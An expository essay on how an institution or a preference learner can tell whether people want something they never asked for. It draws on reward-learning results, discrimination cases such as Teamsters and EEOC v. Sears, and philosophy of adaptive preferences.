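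In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations taught the robot most at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. A want that someone has never tried to satisfy provides no demonstration to start from. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a full set of comparisons leaves fewer possible rewards than a full set of demonstrations or corrections. A demonstration shows only that someone preferred what they did to the other things they could have done from the same starting point. A comparison can involve any two outcomes, so an interviewer can ask a seller to choose between two lives that she can't reach from where she is. The proof assumes that the answers are correct, so the usual problems with surveys still apply.

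Asking is best when the learner doesn't know what a person believes about their chances, or whether they have ever considered the option. The question needs to be private if the answer could get the person into trouble. A trial is better when the person loses nothing by accepting and can easily undo it. A loan for a month meets both conditions, but giving up a stall to try shopkeeping does not. The trial also has to remove the barrier that the learner suspects. If a seller stays away because she dreads the loan officer, and the loan officer makes the offer, her refusal shows very little about what she wants.

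Sometimes the learner should leave its estimate at 0.47 instead of asking. Asking may be unsafe, as with the seller who fears a corrupt inspector, or pointless because no answer would change what anyone does. It may also create the want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them, and that their answers vary with whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain, as it would be for a seller who had never thought of borrowing. A researcher could test for this by interviewing a random half of the sellers before offering the trial to everyone. If more of the interviewed half accept, the interview has changed what people do, and the learner should not count the extra acceptances as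 wants that existed before the interview.

### When people stop taking part

A learner that depends on people taking part gets no new evidence once they stop. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (Zhang, 2026) models two partners, one of whom keeps proposing a new activity. The other sometimes wants it and sometimes joins only as a kindness. The second partner also values being seen as kind, and is seen as less kind when joining looks like self-interest. After each occasion, both get a rough sign of whether the second partner wanted the activity that day.

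Suppose joining is worth 2 to her on days when she would rather not and 6 on days when she wants to, and she loses 10 if she looks self-interested. Her expected loss from joining is 10 times the probability her partner assigns to her wanting the activity. Once that probability passes 0.2, the expected loss is more than 2, so she stops joining on the days she would rather not. But if she joined only on the other days, her partner would know she wanted to, and she would lose the full 10 to gain 6, so she stops joining altogether. Up to a probability of one third, joining every time would still have left both her and her partner better off on average.

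Once the couple stop, they have nothing more to observe, so their shared belief about what she generally wants doesn't change. Zhang set the accuracy of the feedback using diaries in which couples recorded their own sexual desire and guessed their partner's. In all 36 simulated settings that fitted the diaries, at least 95% of the occasions lost over twelve weeks were due to stops that waiting could not end. More accurate feedback from the activity doesn't help a couple who have stopped, because they no longer get any feedback from it.

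Reports that do not depend on taking part in the activity can help. In the main simulation, learning through the activity left the couple with 14.8% less than they would have had with no reports. When the same number of equally accurate reports came from outside the activity, the loss fell by almost half, to 8.4%, but the couple would still have been better off with no reports.

Zhang also gives a case where outside reports do harm. If partners look ahead and each occasion reveals exactly what the second partner wanted, she may join on a day when she would rather not, to prove that she isn't keen. Joining then reveals less about her wishes, which protects her on days when she does want to join. Free daily reports of her wishes remove her reason to do this and worsen the best result the couple can reach. With feedback as rough as in the diaries, the same reports improve that result.

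The model is about couples and its payoffs are assumed, so the percentages don't carry over to banks. But a bank that learns only from applications is in a similar position once sellers stop applying, and it would need to survey them to learn anything new. The model also includes a reason that the attempt rule leaves out, which is that people may avoid trying for something because they don't want others to know they want it.

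### Why behaviour is not enough

Every method described so far assumes something about how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no learner can do without such an assumption. They model a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour.

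Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. A seller who never applies for a loan may want one but expect a refusal, or she may want nothing and act from habit. She may also be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she is doing, or be perfectly irrational and always do what suits her least. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour can't show which explanation is right.

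Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. By that measure, in any reasonable programming language, the last three accounts of the seller are among the simplest possible. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is probably more complicated because it has to describe how real people misjudge their chances. They also show that reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a want from its opposite.

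This result also applies to surveys and trial offers, because answering a question and accepting an offer are also behaviour. In the worked example, the conclusion depended on the assumption that 70% of people who want a loan say yes and only 20% of the others do. If those two figures were swapped, a yes would have lowered the probability from 0.47 to 0.20, and no one could tell from the seller's own behaviour which version was right. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people routinely agree about what others want and how irrational those others are, so people must already share many of these assumptions.

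Researchers can check some of the figures by comparing what people said or did before a barrier was removed with what they did afterwards, if they accept that people who take something up and stick with it usually want it. In the Michigan tuition trial, students who enrolled because of the promise were 1.5 times as likely to have sent the university their exam scores beforehand as those who would not have enrolled even with it. If enrolling marks the students who wanted to go, sending scores is a much weaker signal than the invented survey answer, which was 3.5 times as common among people who wanted a loan. A signal as weak as 1.5 would have raised the silent seller's probability of wanting a loan from 0.47 to only 0.57. The 1.5 figure may itself be too low or too high, since some students who did not enrol had wanted to and were turned down.

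The learner also has to assume that rates measured in one group hold in another. Someone who has faced a barrier for twenty years may be slower to say yes and to accept a trial than the people for whom researchers first removed it. The learner would then underestimate how likely she is to want the thing. It also can't assign a probability to a want that isn't on its list, such as a shared cold store that nobody thinks to ask the sellers about.

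## How much proof to ask for before crediting someone with a want

A preference learner can only estimate the probability that a silent seller wants a loan, however it combines its evidence. The bank then has to decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. It might wrongly ignore a want that deprivation keeps her from expressing, or credit her with a want she doesn't have.

The first mistake harms almost nobody but the seller. She goes without the loan, and since she never applied, nobody at the bank finds out. The second mistake can harm more people. If the bank only writes to her, it loses the price of a stamp. If a city moves her from her cart into a shop, she loses a business she liked, and if shops are scarce, another seller loses the chance to have one. People are also more likely to notice the second mistake, because those affected complain about things they never asked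 for, or leave them unused. Officials who learn only from complaints will therefore hear too little about the first mistake and may demand too much proof.

The right amount of proof depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let π be the probability that she has the want, M the harm of ignoring it if she does, and F the harm of acting on it if she doesn't, including harm to other people. Acting is better when

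π × M > (1 − π) × F

or, rearranged, when π is greater than F/(F + M). The harms in this table are invented:

| Action | F | M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to her about the loan | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Reserve a loan for her for a year | 5 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Give her a loan that another seller would have had | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Move her from her cart to a shop without asking | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |

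In the earlier worked example, the probability that the silent seller wanted a loan was 0.47 before anyone spoke to her. That would justify sending her a letter or reserving a loan for her, but not taking a loan away from someone else. After she told an interviewer that she wanted one, the probability rose to 0.76, which would justify taking the loan away from someone else but not the fourth action. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a standard that treats wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad.

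### The truck drivers who never applied

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) sets out what people must prove if they say they wanted a job but never applied for it. T.I.M.E.-D.C., a trucking company, gave its long-distance driving jobs to white people and hired black and Hispanic workers to service trucks or drive in the city. The government proved a pattern of discrimination, and the courts then had to decide what the company owed to workers who had never asked for a long-distance job.

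The trial judge found convincing evidence of harm for 30 workers and weaker evidence for another four. He had no evidence either way for more than 300 others, but let them compete for future long-distance jobs ahead of the general public. He did not back-date their seniority, which decided who got the best runs and whom the company laid off first. The appeals court treated the whole group as victims and back-dated their seniority too.

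The company argued that nobody who hadn't applied could claim seniority. The justices disagreed, reasoning that if an employer hung a "Whites only" sign on the hiring office door, his victims would include the people it deterred as well as the few who ignored it. He could send the same message by the way he treated applicants, advertised vacancies or answered casual questions. A worker who wanted the job and stayed away only to avoid a "futile gesture" was as much a victim as one who applied. If only applicants could claim, the employers who discriminated most would owe the least, because they would have frightened off everyone who might have applied.

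The government then argued that all the workers should count as victims because they must have known that applying was futile. The justices rejected this too. Knowing that applying is futile explains why someone who wanted the job might not apply, but it doesn't show which workers wanted it. In the terms of the attempt rule, the government had proved that the believed chance, p, was close to zero, but not how high V, the value each worker placed on the job, was.

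The jobs differed enough to make V an open question. Long-distance drivers usually earned more, by from under $1,000 to over $5,000 a year, and didn't have to load their trucks. City drivers had regular hours, slept at home and avoided the dangers of driving long distances at high speed. But at two California terminals in 1971, city drivers also earned substantially more than long-distance drivers.

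The justices noted that many white city drivers, whom the company had not discriminated against, seemed content to stay where they were. The justices used this only to show that not everyone wanted to drive long distances, and it is good evidence of that. It would be a poor guide to how many black and Hispanic workers wanted to drive long distances. White applicants who preferred those jobs could get them from the start, so the white drivers left in the city were more likely to prefer city work than the black and Hispanic drivers, whom the company had sent there regardless of what they wanted.

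The government also proposed to ask the workers whether they would move now, and to treat a yes as proof that they had wanted to move before. But workers who transferred ordinarily started at the bottom, with the worst runs and the greatest risk of a layoff, while the new offer came with years of seniority. The U.S. Supreme Court held that accepting the better offer is weak evidence that a worker would have taken the original one. A refusal would also have been hard to interpret, since a man who would have started at the bottom at 25 may not be willing to at 45.

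Each worker therefore had to show that he would have applied if the company had not discriminated, and to give the qualifications he would have listed on an application. If he did, the company had to prove that it would have had a lawful reason to reject him. The most convincing evidence would be something he had done, such as applying before the 1964 law that banned job discrimination. But the trial judge could also accept an informal inquiry, a remark to someone else, or even credible evidence of an "unexpressed desire". This standard is demanding but can be met, because it doesn't require the application that the discrimination had prevented.

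One part of the ruling makes more sense as law than as an account of what people want. Workers who transferred lost their existing seniority whatever their race, and the justices reasoned that anyone who stayed put to keep it did not want a long-distance job on those terms. Unlike a preference learner, a court has to ask who created a barrier and whether it was lawful. A driver who wants a long-distance job but won't give up fifteen years of seniority for it has an unattempted want, even if the rule that deters him is lawful.

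**Deciding case by case can also misjudge many people.** Suppose 40% of 300 silent workers had wanted the job and no evidence distinguishes them from the rest. Each worker's claim then has a probability of 0.4, so if claims must be more likely than not, all 300 workers lose, including 120 with good claims. If 60% had wanted the job, all 300 would win, including 120 who never wanted it. An employer or charity that knows only the proportion can avoid both results by inviting all 300 to apply and providing enough places for those who want one, 120 in the first case and 180 in the second. Showing that many people in a group have a want takes much less proof than showing that a particular person does.

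### When an employer says that women aren't interested

In a later case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the 1964 law, accused the retailer Sears of keeping women out of commission sales between 1973 and 1980. Women made up 61% of applicants for full-time sales work but only 27% of Sears's new hires for full-time commission sales, according to Schultz and Petterson in *Race, Gender, Work, and Choice*. First-year commission staff earned about twice as much per hour as other sales staff. Sears replied that women were less interested in selling on commission and less qualified for it.

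Sears won at trial and again on appeal, in the Seventh Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears, Roebuck & Company* (1988). Its managers testified that they had tried, with limited success, to recruit women for commission jobs. They said women preferred jobs selling clothes, jewellery and cosmetics, which usually paid by the hour, and disliked the competition and risk of commission work. Surveys of Sears staff supported this. The Commission's own figures had a serious weakness, because the application form did not separate commission sales from other sales, so nobody could tell which job an applicant wanted.

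Women's interest would have had to be much lower than men's to explain the gap. If Sears hired interested men and women at the same rate, women applicants would have had to be only about 24% as likely as men to want commission work. The Commission also estimated that women would have made up 37% of hires if Sears had treated men and women of similar age, education and experience alike. Using that figure, women would have had to be about 62% as likely as men to be interested. The judges thought the estimate left out too much, including interest itself. But even sound evidence that women were less interested does not show that the difference was large enough to explain the gap.

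Women's share of new full-time commission staff also rose from 9.9% in 1972 to 31.1% in 1975. Women's tastes are unlikely to have changed so much in three years. Sears was recruiting women at the time, so some may have needed only an invitation and others some persuasion. The trial judge thought that women had grown more willing to take these jobs over the decade because of more part-time work, better day care, the example of successful saleswomen, and a safer pay scheme that Sears introduced in 1977. These reasons suggest that some of the women had wanted the higher pay all along but not on the original terms. They don't show that Sears discriminated, since the Commission had to prove intent.

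The Seventh Circuit recognised that women might seem uninterested because they had few opportunities, and called this "a chicken-egg problem". The judges said the Commission could have called as witnesses women who had wanted commission work and been turned down, but it had called none. Such witnesses would have strengthened its case, but they would not have included a woman who saw only men selling furnaces and never asked about the job. The appeals judges also had to accept the trial judge's findings unless those findings were clearly wrong, so their ruling is weak evidence of what women wanted.

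In a 1990 article, the law professor Vicki Schultz studied how courts handle this defence. She found that judges in sex discrimination cases usually assumed that women form their job preferences before they look for work, through upbringing or even biology. On that assumption, an employer who hires few women seems only to be respecting their choices. Schultz argued that the jobs and treatment people encounter at work do the most to shape their aspirations. Judges in early race discrimination cases had made much the same argument about black workers.

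In 1992, Schultz and Petterson compared 117 claims in which an employer had used the defence. Judges rejected it in 71% of race claims and 57% of sex claims. In race claims, the rejection rate fell from 86% in the years up to 1977 to 40% afterwards. Schultz and Petterson examined the evidence in the cases and concluded that differences in its strength did not fully explain either pattern. This suggests that the rulings depended partly on what judges already believed about where wants come from, though it doesn't show which judges were right about what workers wanted. The later race figure rests on only 20 claims, and nearly all the cases had gone to trial, so they may not be typical.

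Schultz (2015), in *Taking Sex Discrimination Seriously*, contrasts Sears with Western Electric, which also said that women were not interested in promotion. Its staff could not apply for promotion because the company did not tell them about openings, and supervisors decided who was interested. The company had told supervisors to record every woman who declined a promotion for lack of interest, but none of the 400 to 500 supervisors could produce such a record, and the judge rejected the defence.

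Anyone who says that people lack a want should therefore have to prove it too. Silence is good evidence of indifference only if people knew about the job, could ask for it safely and had a fair chance of getting it. Western Electric could not show that any of these conditions held. Judges do not always require such proof. Schultz and Petterson describe a 1989 case about salmon canneries, in which minority workers testified that nepotism, separate hiring channels and segregated housing had convinced them it was futile to apply for better jobs. The Supreme Court said the workers had not shown that many of them would have applied without these practices.

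### Does it matter what people want now?

Courts ask what a person would have done, but some philosophers doubt that preferences formed in deprivation should carry much weight. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, defends a list of central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be. She accepts that the list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves, and some that many still do not pursue, but she thinks some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

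To limit the paternalism, Nussbaum makes capability the goal and leaves people to decide whether to use it. A government that follows her approach would make sure that a woman could go to school or own property, but would not make her do either. This gives it a reason to remove barriers that nobody has complained about, without having to prove a hidden want. But the list is about what people should be able to do, so a preference learner that treats it as a list of what they want will make the second mistake.

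Defenders of preferences have replied that many deprived people have not changed their preferences but are making the best of poor options. On this view, they are badly off because they cannot have the life they would prefer if it were available and they knew about it. Suppose a seller borrows from a moneylender at ruinous interest because no bank will lend to her. Her choice shows that she prefers borrowing from him to having nothing to sell, but it doesn't show whether she prefers him to a bank, because she did not have that choice.

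This reply is a useful check on hasty claims that poor people have learned to want little. It also makes such claims easier to test, since an interviewer can ask the seller about the bank. The reply works less well for the seller who now hopes only for a better umbrella, because she may sincerely rank the umbrella above the shop. The same defenders argue that people whose tastes really have adapted are usually still better off getting what they now want, so she should get the umbrella whatever anyone learns about the shop.

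Under Serene Khader's definition, whether a preference is adaptive depends on whether it is consistent with basic flourishing, so someone has to judge how another person is living. An outsider can easily mistake a different culture's idea of a good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions, for a damaged preference. Khader locates the problem in how well the person's life goes, rather than in her ability to think for herself, since an outsider who says she lacks that ability has an excuse to ignore everything else she says. Khader also looks first for barriers around the person and presumes that people generally want to flourish. That presumption can only be a starting point, though. It supports the guess that a hungry woman who eats last would like more food, but it doesn't show whether she would like a second cart.

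A more sceptical argument is that if something is wrong with a deprived person's preference, the problem is not that it adapted. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted, and few people would think she secretly wants to perform. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) likewise argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal of them to tell the good from the bad. If this is right, showing that circumstances shaped someone's preference is not enough to show that they have a different, hidden want, which needs its own evidence.

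### A student who turns down college

In the first Michigan trial, about one in ten students promised free tuition didn't go to any college. Suppose one of them went to work in her aunt's garage, and says she likes engines and wants to stay near her family.

A woman who says she would rather work in a garage than go to college may mean it. Or she may have decided years ago that college was for other people, and learned to like the garage afterwards. Coming from a family where nobody went to college doesn't settle the question, since a doctor's son may study medicine only because everyone around him did. Her preference would be less convincing if it rested on a mistake, such as thinking she would have to repay the tuition, or if it changed as soon as she met a student from a town like hers. It would be more convincing if she knew what the course involved, had visited the campus and still preferred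 the garage.

The philosophical positions lead to different advice about her. Nussbaum's approach depends on whether she could really have gone to college, which takes more than tuition. If her parents needed her wages, the promise did not give her a real choice. Khader's definition gives little reason to call her preference adaptive, because a skilled trade among people she loves is consistent with flourishing. Someone who relies on her own appraisal would ask whether she is glad to have this preference, and might ask again in a few years. By then, though, working at the garage would have shaped her tastes, as college would have if she had gone.

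A counsellor should accept a student's account that she doesn't want to go to college unless there is evidence against it. If he wrongly assumes she secretly wants to go and pushes her into it, she could lose years of work she values. If he wrongly accepts her refusal, she could lose a degree she would have been glad of. The university can reduce the second loss by keeping the offer open for a few years, so nobody has to be certain about her wants at 18.

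### Making the attempt cheap and safe

Keeping an offer open is one example of a wider compromise, in which an institution lowers the cost and danger of trying and lets people decide, so that it doesn't have to work out what each person wants. If an application costs a seller a tenth of a day's takings and the bank approves nine in ten, her attempt threshold is about a ninth of a day's takings. If she knows all this and still doesn't apply, we can reasonably conclude that she has little use for a loan.

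The trucking company agreed to something similar in a settlement of part of the case. It would recruit black and Hispanic workers, accept an application from anyone who inquired, even if it had no vacancy, and tell them when jobs opened. If the company had done this from the start, it would have avoided the dispute over who had wanted which job. Such measures can change what happens in the future, but the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that they do nothing for people whom discrimination had already discouraged from applying. Someone must still assess what each of those people had wanted.

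Easy attempts are also weaker evidence of a want, since someone who presses a button may only be curious. When attempts are easy, the institution has to process more applications, and if it can't grant them, it disappoints more people, as the Michigan admissions office feared. It also has to make attempts safe, because a free complaints line won't help a seller who thinks the market inspector will learn her name.

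Shrunken wishes are the hardest to find this way. The seller who hopes only for an umbrella will not apply for a shop, however easy it is to apply. A city could let her run one for a month, or introduce her to someone who moved from a cart to a shop. But this would influence her as well as give her a choice, and could create the want the city hoped to find. The city should at least tell her what can go wrong and leave her free to go back to her cart.

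**Some choices can't be made safe because they can't be undone.** An easy form does little to help a driver who will lose fifteen years of seniority if he transfers. The company could make the transfer a trial by letting him return to his old job within six months with his seniority intact, but a decision to have a child can't be made reversible. Some changes also alter what people value, so a person may end up glad of a choice that she had good reason to refuse beforehand. In these cases, the institution should ask for much stronger evidence before it encourages anyone, and the person needs time and good information more than a short form.

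**When places are scarce, lowering the cost of applying reveals more of the people who want one, but gives fewer places to those who want one most.** Suppose the bank in town B has only ten loans and draws lots among the applicants. If applying costs a day's takings, about 100 people will apply, because with more applicants the odds would be too poor for anyone who values a loan at 10 days' takings. The 100 include all 60 sellers who value a loan at 30, so the average winner values it at 22. If the bank cuts the cost to a tenth of a day's takings, all 600 people who want a loan apply, and the bank learns how many there are. But the average winner now values the loan at only 12, and the chance of winning for a seller who values it at 30 falls from one in ten to one in sixty.

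Raising the cost again would favour not only the keenest sellers but also those who could best afford to lose a day's takings. The truck drivers' case had the same shortage, since several workers might have a fair claim to one vacancy, and laid-off drivers who had done nothing wrong were waiting to return. The justices left the trial judge to balance these claims once he knew how many workers had proved theirs. A bank could likewise count the people who want loans with a free register, then use a separate rule, such as need, to choose who gets its ten loans.
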